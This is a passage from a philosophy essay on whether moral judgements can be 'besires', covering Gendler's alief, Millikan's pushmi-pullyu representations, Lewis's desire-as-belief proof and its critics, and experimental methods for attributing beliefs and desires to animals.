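*Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) describes an alief as roughly an innate or habitual "propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way". Because the behavioural response is part of the alief, explaining behaviour by an alief can easily become restating the behaviour. For example, we might say the visitor hung back because she was in a state that included a readiness to hang back. If we knew nothing else about the alief, this would explain her retreat about as well as saying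 that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

Gendler's fuller account partly answers this objection. She says that an alief activates a motor routine without necessarily carrying it out. Visitors who stride to the middle of the Skywalk can therefore have the same alief as those who cling to the side, so the alief is not just another name for retreating. We could look for it in someone standing still by measuring whether their leg muscles have tensed as if to step back, which would be evidence of a readiness to retreat.

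The readiness, the fear and the appearance of a cliff need not form a single state. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, points out that they seem to come in a sequence, in which the sight of the drop produces anxiety, which makes the visitor hesitate. If so, we may explain her behaviour better by saying how the parts affect one another than by giving the combination a name. Suppose a sedative removed her fear, and she then walked across normally while the drop looked just as steep. We would conclude that the fear had been holding her back, and calling the combination an alief would add little to that explanation.

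In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum makes a similar complaint about all of Gendler's examples and also presents a dilemma. If an alief can represent something as being the case, it is hard to distinguish from a belief, since someone who believes there is a tiger in the bed will also be afraid and ready to run. If it is only a string of associated ideas, it can't explain what Gendler wants it to explain.

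Mandelbaum illustrates the second half of the dilemma with an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to consume the sugar from the bottle marked as cyanide, although they had attached the label themselves. Gendler gives the content of their alief as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". But if these ideas just follow one another through a participant's mind, they don't explain why she avoids that bottle rather than some other object. In another experiment, people who held a warm cup of coffee became friendlier in general, not towards the cup in particular. To direct the fear at the bottle, the participant seems to need a more structured thought, such as "this is cyanide".

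People also seem to draw inferences from such thoughts. Fans of George Clooney will pay a lot for a bandana he has worn, but far less if someone has washed it since. They would deny that his essence was ever in the cloth, yet they behave as if they had concluded that washing removes it. Mandelbaum suspects that they have an ordinary but unconscious belief that it does, which contradicts what they consciously believe. We would need more evidence for that belief than the high price they offer for the worn bandana. The lower price after washing provides some, because merely liking things that Clooney has touched would not lead us to expect it.

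Nagel suggests that desires might explain some of the cases. Our desire for self-preservation may be so strong and inflexible that even the appearance of a cliff triggers it. This explanation avoids positing a new kind of state, but it also needs support, since we can't infer that the desire is inflexible just from the visitor's hesitation. Nagel also raises a problem for the claim that aliefs work without desire. Two animals may know equally well where some food is, but the hungry one goes after it and the full one doesn't. If Gendler says that they have different aliefs, she has to multiply aliefs to match the behaviour. If she says that they have the same alief and that hunger makes the difference, she is using desire to explain the behaviour.

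Research on spider phobia raises the same problem for people. Nagel cites a study in which phobic and non-phobic participants had equally negative automatic associations with spiders on several measures. The researchers concluded that people without the phobia can override these associations, while people with it can't or don't try to. If Gendler says that both groups have the same alief, then the alief doesn't explain why only one group is phobic, and she still has to say what enables the other group to override it.

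Other critics doubt that a single explanation covers all of Gendler's cases. Imagination may explain the shriek in the cinema, while perception and a desire to stay alive may explain the reaction to the Skywalk. Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category but uses it to explain less than Gendler does.

Gendler anticipated the objection that an alief is just three states occurring together. She replied that a single state may take three words to describe. She also suggested that beliefs, desires and imaginings could develop out of more primitive patterns, rather than the other way round. One such pattern is a baby's association of its mother with warmth and with pursing its lips to drink. Her first point is fair, but it shows only that an alief could be one state. As with moral judgement and motivation, we would have better reason to think it is one if the fear and the readiness to retreat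 always weakened together.

Mandelbaum suggests that alief could also be a useful category if aliefs were shown to change through habit and not through evidence. A visitor who reads the engineers' report on the Skywalk should then stay about as nervous as before, while one who crosses it every day for a month should become calmer. Because this prediction could be false, an explanation that relied on it would do more than redescribe the hesitation. But it still wouldn't distinguish an alief from an ordinary fear that resists argument.

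### Signals that describe and direct

Gendler's suggestion about babies resembles an earlier proposal about animals. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the call both describes the situation (there is food here now) and directs the chicks (come and eat). Millikan named such representations after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. The call has two contents, as moral besires would.

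Millikan bases these contents on how past calls helped chicks and so kept hens making them, not just on the fact that a chick runs when it hears the call. Hens still make the call because it has led chicks to food and so nourished them, which it could do only when there was food to find. A call can therefore misrepresent. If a hen calls over bare ground and a chick comes, the call has directed the chick as it should but has described the ground falsely. The call also need not work every time. Millikan compares it to the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

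The chick's behaviour would also make sense if it believed there was food by the hen and wanted to eat. Millikan thinks this attributes too much to the chick, which would have to form the belief, call up the desire, and combine the two through practical reasoning. She assumes instead that the call leads straight to the action, so that where the chick goes depends directly on where the food is. A state that only describes the facts or only directs the animal towards a goal is of no use until the animal can combine facts with goals. So Millikan regards representations that both describe and direct as more primitive than beliefs or desires, and not as a combination of them.

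A creature with only states of this kind would use each piece of information for just one kind of behaviour. If a chick were like this, we could say that it believes there is food by the hen and wants to eat, but its behaviour would fit other pairs of belief and desire equally well. We have grounds for attributing a separate belief and desire only if the two can vary independently. We would have some reason to distinguish what a chick believes from what it wants if it remembered where the food was, ignored it when full, and later used the same memory to avoid a rival that feeds there. Danón's *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* likewise distinguishes "pure" states of Millikan's kind from more complex ones that let an animal respond more flexibly.

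Whether an animal's inner state is a belief or a hybrid depends on what the animal can do with the information. The honeybee's dance is a hybrid because it both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan mentions evidence that a bee first marks the place on a kind of map in its head. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to that place, the mark is also a hybrid rather than a belief about where the nectar is.

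Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that Millikan's category may include too much. Theories like hers explain what a state represents by its biological function. Artiga argues that adding the claim that simple representations both describe and direct to such a theory implies that all representations do both. The category would then not distinguish a chick's response to a call from a person's belief about the date of a battle. One could reply by keeping the category and giving up the theory, since the difference between acting directly on a signal and reasoning from a belief and a desire does not depend on any particular account of representation.

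Millikan thinks that people have states of this kind too, and suggests that intentions are among them. If a woman intends to take the 9:15 train, the intention directs her to the station, and she can also rely on it as a description of her morning when a friend asks whether she is free at ten. Millikan argues that storing the same information twice would be wasteful for the brain. This is a reason to expect a single state but not direct evidence of one, since brains may well be wasteful.

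Millikan also suggests that we first grasp social norms through thoughts that describe and prescribe at once. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is telling a child both what people do and what to do. Such thoughts are closer to moral judgement than thirst or hope is, and small children may grasp norms this way. But Millikan allows that adults can separate the description from the prescription. A man can know that his family don't eat peas with their fingers and still eat them that way when he is alone.

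## Lewis's proof that desire cannot always equal belief about what is good

Particular cases rarely settle whether someone has a besire or a separate belief and desire that occur together, because each side can usually redescribe the cases. David Lewis tried a proof instead. If believing that something is good were the same as desiring it, we might expect people to desire things exactly as much as they are confident that they are good. Lewis stated this idea in decision-theoretic terms and derived a contradiction from it.

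### Desire as belief

Lewis first published the argument in 1988 and simplified it in 1996 in *Desire as belief II* (reprinted 1999). He argues against a thesis he called Desire as Belief. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, state it as the claim that for every proposition A there is another proposition G, which we can read as "A is good", such that any rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as she believes G. In symbols, V(A) = C(G), where V(A) is how desirable she finds A and C(G) is her credence in G. For a given A, G is the same for everyone and at all times, and the equation must still hold after the agent learns something new. Since credences run from 0 to 1, we have to measure desirability on that scale too.

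Hájek and Pettit quote a remark in which Lewis treats three descriptions as equivalent: a desire that necessarily accompanies a belief, a belief that functions as a desire, and a state that is both at once (a besire). His proof therefore applies to besires, provided that the belief and the desire in a besire are always equally strong. It does not apply to Park's version, in which confidence and motivation can vary separately.

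### The proof

Suppose Ruth does not know whether her brother will move back to their home town, or whether it would be good if he did. Let A be the proposition that he moves back, and G the proposition that his moving back would be good. She has a credence of 1/2 in each and regards them as independent, so learning that one is true would not change her credence in the other.

The proof uses two ideas from decision theory. One is conditional probability. Ruth's credence in G given A is the share of her credence in A that goes to A and G together. She gives credence 1/2 to A and 1/4 to A and G together, so her credence in G given A is 1/4 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, this becomes her credence in G if she learns A and nothing else.

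The other idea is expected value. Ruth's desire for A is the average value of the ways A might come true, weighted by how likely she thinks each is given A. She thinks that if her brother moves back, he is as likely to get on with their mother (value 0.8) as to quarrel with her (value 0.2). So she values his moving back at (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. This equals her credence in G, so her desire and belief match so far.

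Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give a short version of the proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. Learning A does not change how desirable A is. The average already covered only the cases in which Ruth's brother moves back, so when she hears that he is moving, the weights and values in it stay the same.
2. According to the thesis, A is as desirable to her as she is confident of G, both before and after she learns A.
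3. Her credence in G is C(G) before she learns A, and C(G given A) afterwards.
4. So C(G) must equal C(G given A).
5. The thesis applies to every rational agent, whatever she has learned, so this equation must survive any new evidence.

Ruth then consults an aunt who knows her brother's plans and is an excellent judge of what would be good. Ruth asks whether at least one of A and G is true, and the aunt says yes. This rules out the possibility that both are false and leaves the other three possibilities equally likely.

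| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| He moves back, and this is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He moves back, and this is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He stays, but moving back would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| He stays, and moving back would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Ruth's credence in G is now 2/3, because G is true in two of the three remaining possibilities. Her credence in G given A is still 1/2, because her brother moves back in two of them and this is good in one of those two. The equation in step 4 no longer holds, so the thesis is false.

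The example also shows why the desire and the belief stop matching. The aunt's answer raises Ruth's credence that her brother's moving back would be good to 2/3, but only by ruling out a case in which he stays. How much she desires his moving back depends only on the cases in which he moves. The answer does not affect those, so she still values his moving back at 0.5.

The proof does not work if Ruth already gives no credence to one of the four possibilities. But Williams (2010) remarks in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that a defender who could maintain the thesis only in such cases would already have lost. Requiring desire and belief to match only roughly does not help either, because the gap can be large, as Hájek and Pettit point out. If Ruth had begun with a credence of 0.01 that her brother would move and 0.1 that moving would be good, the aunt's answer would have raised her credence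 in G to about 0.92 but left her credence in G given A at 0.1.

### What the proof rules out

If the proof is sound, no state can be both a desire for A and a belief in a fixed proposition G, with the two always equally strong however the agent's evidence changes. A belief could still motivate someone without a further desire. For example, the woman on the stairs could be moved by her belief that helping is right, as long as the strength of her motivation does not always equal her confidence.

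The thesis also has less to do with the Humean theory of motivation than Lewis supposed. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, treat it as a claim about what rationality requires, and quote Michael Smith's remark that Humeans can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together. A Humean could therefore accept the thesis and still say that the belief and the desire are separate states.

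Bradley and Stefánsson give another reason to reject an exact match, and it does not depend on how people learn. Two friends you care about equally, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard and will drown unless someone saves them. You are almost certain, say with credence 0.95, that saving Ann would be good. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, meaning you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. The thesis then implies that your credence that saving both would be good is about 1.9, but credence cannot exceed 1.

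To avoid this result, you would have to be at most about half sure that saving Ann would be good. With six friends in the water, you could be no surer that saving any particular one would be good than that a die will land on six. The example seems decisive against the simple thesis, because it shows that the thesis equates how sure we are that something is good with how good we think it is. These can differ, since we can be certain that a biscuit would be slightly nice.

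### Price's conditional version

The aunt's answer caused trouble through a case in which Ruth's brother stays, so an obvious repair is to leave such cases out. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, defended the view that an agent desires A as strongly as she believes G given A, or V(A) = C(G given A). For Ruth, C(G given A) is 1/2 both before and after the aunt's answer, which is how much she values the move. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, explains that Lewis's proof does not refute this version.

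Lewis replied that Price's view amounts to one he called Desire by Necessity. On that view, all rational people desire A to the extent that they believe a single proposition given A, namely that something objectively good happens. Two rational people with the same beliefs would then have to want the same things. Lewis called this "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". Campbell answers that the proposition could differ between people, so people with the same beliefs could still want different things.

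Even if Campbell is right, Price's version does not give us a besire. Ruth's credence in G given A is her credence in A and G together divided by her credence in A. Lewis argued in 1976 that there is no general way to find a proposition whose credence always equals such a ratio. By his argument, even her credence in "If he moves back, it will be good" can't always equal it. Campbell notes that this is controversial. If it is right, what Ruth wants may depend entirely on what she believes, but no single belief is her desire.

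Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes a related view that allows for degrees of goodness. On this view, the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. Ruth's calculation about her brother and mother has this form if we take 0.8 and 0.2 to be how good she thinks each outcome would be. The view also avoids the problem about Ann and Bob, because saving both can be twice as good as saving one even if you are equally sure that each would be good.

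Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this view, and disagree only about whether people's desires ultimately determine what is good. If he is right, knowing that the view is true would not settle whether anyone has a besire. The view may also conflict with other plausible assumptions. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

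### Letting "good" change its meaning

Lewis's thesis requires a single proposition G for all agents at all times. Hájek and Pettit suggest letting G vary, so that for each agent in each state of mind, some proposition plays that part. The word "good" would then work somewhat like "here", which refers to different places when different people say it. Some theories of ethics have this consequence. For example, if "A is good" just means "I approve of A", Ruth and her brother express different propositions when they say it.

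This blocks the proof. After the aunt's answer, Ruth's credence in the old proposition G is 2/3, but the words "his moving back would be good" may now express a different proposition, in which her credence is 1/2.

Lewis thought that this was too easy. If we may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one with the right credence. For example, Ruth's credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads matches her desire that her brother move back, but nobody would say that her desire is a belief about a coin. Hájek and Pettit reply that some theories specify the proposition in advance. On many consequentialist theories, the right act is the one with the best expected results, and a consequentialist can hold that these expectations are the agent's own. What makes an act right for Ruth then changes when her credences do.

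This reply succeeds only if we have a reason to interpret "good" as we do other than that it makes the equation true. Otherwise we are inferring Ruth's belief from her desire, so we can't use the belief to explain the desire. We can avoid this difficulty by stating in advance, as part of the theory, how the meaning of "good" changes.

Such theories also make disagreement harder to explain. If Ruth says the move would be good and her brother denies it, but each is reporting only approval or disapproval, they are not contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they are like-minded can treat a difference in attitude as a sign that at least one of them has gone wrong. This explains why Ruth and her brother might keep talking, but each still seems to think the other has said something false.

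### Challenges to the decision theory

Bradley and List question whether the proof uses the right kind of evidence. They distinguish purely factual propositions, such as that Ruth's brother moves back, from purely evaluative ones about what would be good. The proof's evidence, "A or G", mixes the two kinds. If Ruth's credences about facts are independent of her credences about value, purely factual news will not change her credence in G, and her desire and belief can continue to match. Williams similarly doubts that every proposition is one a rational person could learn by itself.

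But Ruth seems to learn such a mixed proposition from her aunt, and people often take advice from others they trust about what is good. Factual news also often changes people's views about value. If Ruth heard that her brother had started drinking again, she might well change her mind about whether his moving back would be good. Bradley and List accept that facts and values are sometimes correlated. They think a defender of the thesis should then give up the assumption that learning A never changes how desirable A is.

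Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this assumption is false in any case, at least on the standard interpretation of the decision theory Lewis used. Richard Jeffrey, who invented the theory, measured a proposition's desirability by how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are already sure that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news. So as a proposition becomes certain, its desirability approaches that of a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't", which tells you nothing new.

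Suppose Ruth values her brother's staying away at 0.3. Before she hears anything, her prospects are worth (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4, so the news that he is moving back would improve them by 0.1. Once she knows he is moving back, her prospects are worth 0.5, and hearing the news again would add nothing. The move's value to her stays at 0.5 by Lewis's measure but falls from 0.1 to 0 by the news measure.

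The simple thesis still fails when desire is measured by news value. Once Ruth has learned something, its news value is neutral, whatever she has learned. If her confidence that a thing is good had to match its news value, she would be as confident that a car crash was good after learning of the crash as she would be that her brother's move was good after learning of the move. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this kind of result by letting the content of propositions about value change as the agent learns, much as Hájek and Pettit do.

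Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest switching to causal decision theory, in which an act's desirability depends on what it would cause, not on what it is evidence for. Carrying an umbrella, for example, is evidence of rain but does not cause it. If we measure desirability this way, learning A can change how desirable A is, so the first step of the proof fails.

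Williams rebuilds the proof for two of the main formulations of causal decision theory. He finds that the proof fails for a third, but argues that this formulation leads to bad choices. In his example, you get one sweet if you refuse to play the devil's game. If you play, you toss a coin a great many times and get two sweets, unless every toss lands heads, in which case you go to hell. On some theories of what would happen if you played, it is simply true that the coin would not land heads every time. Hell then has no weight in the third formulation, and playing is the right choice. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the case of Ann and Bob counts against the simple thesis under any version of causal decision theory, since saving both is still about twice as valuable as saving one.

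Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the proof may apply only to agents who are far more rational than any real person. This is probably true, but it does little to help an anti-Humean who thinks that being rational makes people want what they believe to be good.

### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory identifies desires with beliefs about reasons, rather than beliefs about what is good. According to *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, to want to do something just is to believe that you have a reason to do it, meaning that something counts in favour of doing it. Such a belief has two contents, as Little's besires do. It represents you as having a reason to act, and it can move you to act.

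On Gregory's view, as a review in *Mind* of his book *Desire as Belief* (2021) explains, the strength of a desire is how weighty you take the reason to be, not how confident you are that you have it. You may be certain that you have a reason to eat a biscuit but want it only a little, because you think the reason is minor. Lewis's simple proof therefore does not apply to Gregory's view. A version of it might apply if, when a person is unsure how weighty a reason is, the strength of her desire to act should match the weight she expects the reason to have. Lewis extended his argument to degrees of goodness, and the same reasoning seems to work for weights. Gregory could respond as Price and Broome do, by making the expectation conditional on the act.

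The view explains why desires often respond to evidence. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory also describes how a trailer for *The King's Speech* made the film look very dull, but he wanted to see it after friends told him it was excellent. A Humean can explain this too, by saying that Gregory already wanted to see good films and came to believe this was one. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence.

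People also seem to believe that they have reasons to do things they don't want to do. Gregory (2022) considers Sarah, who says there are good reasons for her to give to charity but she doesn't want to. One of Gregory's strategies is to say that people who deny having a desire often mean that they have a contrary one. For example, someone who says she has no desire to get out of bed may mean that she wants to stay in it.

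Gregory explains weakness of will by distinguishing desire from motivation. Sally knows that she has very good reasons to stop smoking but goes on smoking. Gregory thinks that she wants to stop but that her desire doesn't motivate her enough, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always do so. She would say that she would prefer to stop, and she finds her situation frustrating, which is some evidence that she wants to stop, apart from what she does about smoking. But, as with the two officials and the bribe, her belief can't explain why she goes on smoking when someone with the same belief stops.

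The review raises the opposite problem, that people may want things they believe they have no reason to pursue. It adapts the example of the man who wants to drink paint. He has been working in the hot sun, and the creamy red paint reminds him of a strawberry smoothie. He is strongly drawn to it, although he knows it would taste awful and is convinced he has no reason to drink it. The reviewer thinks the man's desire is not a belief.

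Gregory could reply that the person in the counterexample has only an urge or an appetite. That may be right, since people have bodily urges they would not call wants. But Gregory needs a way to tell an urge from a desire other than by whether the person believes he has a reason to act. Otherwise Gregory could dismiss every counterexample, much as Tenenbaum does by saying that unmotivated people never fully believed.

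## Evidence from surroundings, needs and varied tests

We can ask a man looking at a tin of paint whether he thinks he has any reason to drink it, but people who study animals can't question a rat or a monkey this way, so they have had to look for other evidence of what an animal believes and wants. Much of what they and the philosophers who advise them have proposed also applies to people.

### What an animal senses and what it goes on wanting

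Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, starts by describing a method of attributing beliefs and desires to animals that would be worthless. We take one thing an animal did, attribute to it any belief and desire that would have led to that action, and then start afresh with the next thing it did. If it climbs a tree, perhaps it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there. As with the man at the refrigerator, endlessly many other pairs of belief and desire would fit. The method also gives no predictions, because nothing connects what the animal wants now with what it will want in ten minutes.

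Bennett adds two constraints. First, an animal's beliefs must depend in some regular way on its surroundings and on what its sense organs can pick up. If there was no smoke, glow or warmth for the animal to detect, we aren't justified in saying that it thought there was a fire in the tree. Second, its basic desires must stay the same or change slowly, unless something we can observe changes them. If an animal wanted food an hour ago but doesn't want it now, we should be able to find out that it has eaten.

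We have to work out an animal's beliefs and desires together, rather than the beliefs first. This takes one hypothesis about what it tends to believe in various surroundings and another about what it lastingly wants, which together must fit what it does on many occasions. *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) describes an animal that screams at an eagle. Someone suggests that the animal wanted to eat the eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead. This pair fits the scream perfectly, but the animal has never seen a scream kill anything, so it is hard to see how it could have come by the belief. And if it wants to eat eagles today, it should want to eat them tomorrow, which we can test by leaving a dead one in its path.

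Both constraints rest on assumptions. To apply the first, we need to know what the animal can see, hear and smell, which takes separate experiments. The second would fail for an animal whose basic desires changed rapidly with no outward sign. Bennett accepts that we could neither predict nor explain what such an animal did, but he thinks that, because of evolution, no such animals exist. His view is plausible for hunger and fear but less so for some human wants, such as a sudden wish to hear a particular song, where we probably have to rely more on what people tell us.

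### One trigger or dozens

The constraints rule out silly attributions, but they don't show that an animal has any beliefs. Bennett's main example is an alarm call. An animal makes a certain noise whenever it sees a clear sky with a black patch near the middle that fills at least 1% of its visual field. The noise may be a fixed response to black patches, innate or learned. Or the animal may want its group to be safe, think that it sees a predator, and call to warn the others.

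To test the first explanation, we keep the black patch and vary everything else. If the animal still calls, the explanation does well. But suppose we then find that the animal also calls when it hears a certain rustle in the grass, when it catches a certain scent, when the birds suddenly go quiet, and in dozens of other situations. We could write a separate rule for each trigger, but the longer the list gets, the more we should want a single explanation. Bennett says that our search for one could turn out in three ways:

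- We find nothing that the situations have in common.
- We find a faint smell or a high-pitched sound that was present every time. One simple rule then covers all the calls after all.
- We find that the situations share only one thing, which is that each gives the animal evidence that a predator is nearby.

In the last case, Bennett thinks we are justified in saying that the animal believes there is a predator nearby. No description simpler than "there is a predator nearby" captures what the situations have in common.

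The situations must share evidence of a predator, not an actual predator, so that if a hawk-shaped kite sets off the call, we can say that the animal made a mistake. The call can be the same noise every time, since only the triggers need to vary. Bennett doubts that the opposite case is possible, in which the same smell led an animal to run, climb or dig, and whichever it did usually got it food. The animal's success would be "just magic" unless it was picking up some difference between the occasions that let it know which to do.

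Bennett uses the same reasoning to decide which belief or desire to attribute. An animal whose call sends others up trees may want them to climb, or it may want them to think there is a leopard about. If they always climb when it calls, the first explanation is enough. Even if some climb, some freeze and some hide, the caller may only have learned that they don't get eaten when it calls. To show that it wants to give them a belief, we would need a call about something with many unrelated uses, such as an object that the animals could eat, shelter under or crack coconuts with. Bennett was unsure whether any nonhuman animal would ever provide such evidence.

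In the earlier essay on folk psychology, Bennett holds that a creature really has beliefs and desires only if no simpler rule explains its behavior. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly seems to want the fly. If we learned that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, Bennett expects we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still act on beliefs and desires. Bennett replies that few people will feel sure the creature has thoughts if it makes its one movement in response to only one kind of stimulus, but that it passes his test if it does so in response to many different clues.

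This seems right as a rule about evidence. If "it puts out its tongue whenever a fly is there" covers everything the chameleon does, adding that it wants the fly doesn't help us predict anything more. The rule is more doubtful as an account of what it takes to have a belief, because an animal might have a belief that happens to affect only one of its habits.

Bennett also leaves open whether the animal that calls would still believe that a predator was nearby if it had thousands of separate mechanisms, one for each trigger, and no single item responsible for the whole pattern. Bennett is sometimes strongly inclined to say that it would. On that view, to have a belief is to behave in a certain complex way, and the behaviour is not a sign of something further inside. The answer matters for besires. If beliefs and desires are inner items, then whether a moral judgement is one state or two is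 partly a question about what is in the head. If they are patterns in behaviour, it is hard to see what the question could be about except whether the belief-like pattern and the desire-like pattern ever occur separately.

### What an agent ought to believe and want

Dennett (1971) suggests in *Intentional Systems* that we begin by assuming an agent is well designed. Someone playing against a good chess computer can't follow its program, but she can often predict its next move by asking what the best move would be, given the position and the aim of checkmate. Dennett thinks we could do the same with creatures on a distant planet, however strange they looked, provided natural selection had shaped them. We would work out what they need to survive and breed, and which facts about their surroundings would help them get those things. We could then attribute to them desires for what they need and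 beliefs about those facts.

Dennett later stated the method as three rough principles, which Stich (2011) quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*. An agent has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, its needs and its history. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the feasible ways of meeting them. And it does what would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires.

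Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and a piece of cheese at another. We know before it moves that it will go towards the cheese. We attribute the beliefs because the mouse has eyes and is facing the holes, and the desires because mice need food and cats eat mice. Dennett admits that these attributions depend on one another and says that only three things constrain them: the creature's evident needs, regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

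Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about language. An interpreter who doesn't know a language has to work out what its speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, because each depends on the other. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about plain matters. If everyone in a village utters the same sentence whenever it starts to rain, we should take it to mean that it is raining. Taking it to mean that it is dry would make them all wrong every time. He thought that if we could find no way to interpret a creature as largely consistent and largely right, we would have no reason to say that it had beliefs.

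The obvious objection to both philosophers is that people are often mistaken and sometimes irrational. In one of Stich's examples, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change. If we insist that the boy is rational, we have to say he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or means to cheat. Stich would first suppose that the boy isn't very good at sums yet. Desires also pose a problem. Stich imagines a man called Brown who collects spiders and spends his holiday hunting for one in the Nevada desert, though he dislikes the heat and doesn't find spiders pretty. It would be odd to say that Brown ought to want the spider.

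Appealing to natural selection doesn't remove the difficulty, because selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. Stich describes an animal that falls ill once after eating something and from then on treats everything similar as poisonous. Most of its beliefs about those foods may be false, but it will do very well if there is plenty else to eat.

Dennett's 1971 paper contains the beginnings of a reply. He says that we start by assuming an agent is rational, and lower our estimate when its performance reveals flaws. On this account, when a prediction fails, we first ask whether the person missed some information or cares about different things, and only then doubt that he is rational. Stich thinks this gets the order wrong for familiar mistakes such as bad arithmetic, and he seems to be right. He prefers an idea he finds in W. V. Quine, that we interpret other people by imagining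 ourselves in their position. We know that we make slips, so we expect other people to make them too.

The order matters less if we can check the result. A boy who wants to cheat will make mistakes in his own favour, whereas a boy who can't add will sometimes hand over too much. We could also give him the same sums on paper with no money involved. So we can start by assuming that an agent is rational, as long as evidence other than the act in question can overturn the assumption. If nothing could overturn it, we could invent a sensible motive for every mistake, just as we could explain tree-climbing by imaginary fires.

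### Changing the link and changing the value

Psychologists can change what an animal has reason to believe or want and see whether its behaviour changes too. In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that an act must pass two such tests before we explain it by the animal's desire for an outcome and its belief that the act brings that outcome about. To test for the belief, we change the link between the act and the outcome, for example by giving the animal food only when it does not press a lever. To test for the desire, we leave the link alone and make the outcome less valuable to the animal. If the animal presses the lever because it wants food and believes that pressing brings it, either change should reduce its pressing.

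Heyes and Dickinson explain in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995) why watching animals in the wild is not enough to tell rational action from a fixed reaction. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so a fixed reaction will look rational there. We have to put the animal in a situation where its usual reaction does not benefit it.

In one example, a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then changed the setup so that pecking cancelled the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing, and after a while stopped. Because it had stopped, the food came back, and the pigeon began to peck again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

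The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that animals in experiments like this might still believe that their act brings food. Chicks that ran after a retreating food bowl, for instance, might have reached it often enough, perhaps 30% of the time, to sustain the belief. But the pigeon resumed pecking just after it had got food by not pecking. If a belief that pecking brings food had been guiding it, those meals should have weakened the belief. A simpler explanation is that the signal attracted pecks whenever it had recently been paired with food, whatever the pecks led to.

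In an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), they earned 100 pellets in training, the first 50 at one per press and the rest at about one for every nine presses. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how the experimenters then made the pellets unpleasant for one group, by letting the rats eat them and then injecting lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. Another group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. When the experimenters let all the rats press the lever again, without giving them any pellets, the first group also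 pressed less.

The absence of pellets matters because, if pressing had produced them, each press would have led to a nasty taste, which could have discouraged even a rat that pressed purely from habit. But no rat had ever pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets now taste nasty.

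Millikan thinks a hen's call works on chicks through a hybrid state, a single state that both indicates food and sends the animal to get it. If the lever had worked on the rats in this way, making the pellets unpleasant at another time should have made no difference until the rats pressed the lever and tasted one. But they pressed less, which suggests that what they had learned about the lever was separate from their wanting the pellets. Someone who thinks that only moral judgements are besires can accept this. But the experiment changed the wanting and left the information alone, which nobody has managed to do neatly for moral judgement.

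### The same press after long training

In a 1982 experiment that Nelson describes, Adams tested whether practice makes a difference. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others earned 500, always at one per press. Adams then made half of each group averse to the pellets and again tested all the rats with no pellets available. The averse rats pressed significantly less than the others if they had earned 100 pellets, but about as much if they had earned 500. When pressing produced pellets again, the averse rats in both groups pressed less than the others, so those that had earned 500 did dislike the pellets.

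Long training affected the belief test in a similar way. In a 1998 study by Dickinson and colleagues, rats earned either 120 or 360 food pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then also delivered a sugar solution at random times, every 30 seconds on average, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training learned to press that lever less, while those with more training pressed both levers equally.

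Two rats may press the same lever in the same way, one because it wants a pellet and the other from habit. Someone who watched only the pressing would say that both want a pellet, and would be wrong about the second.

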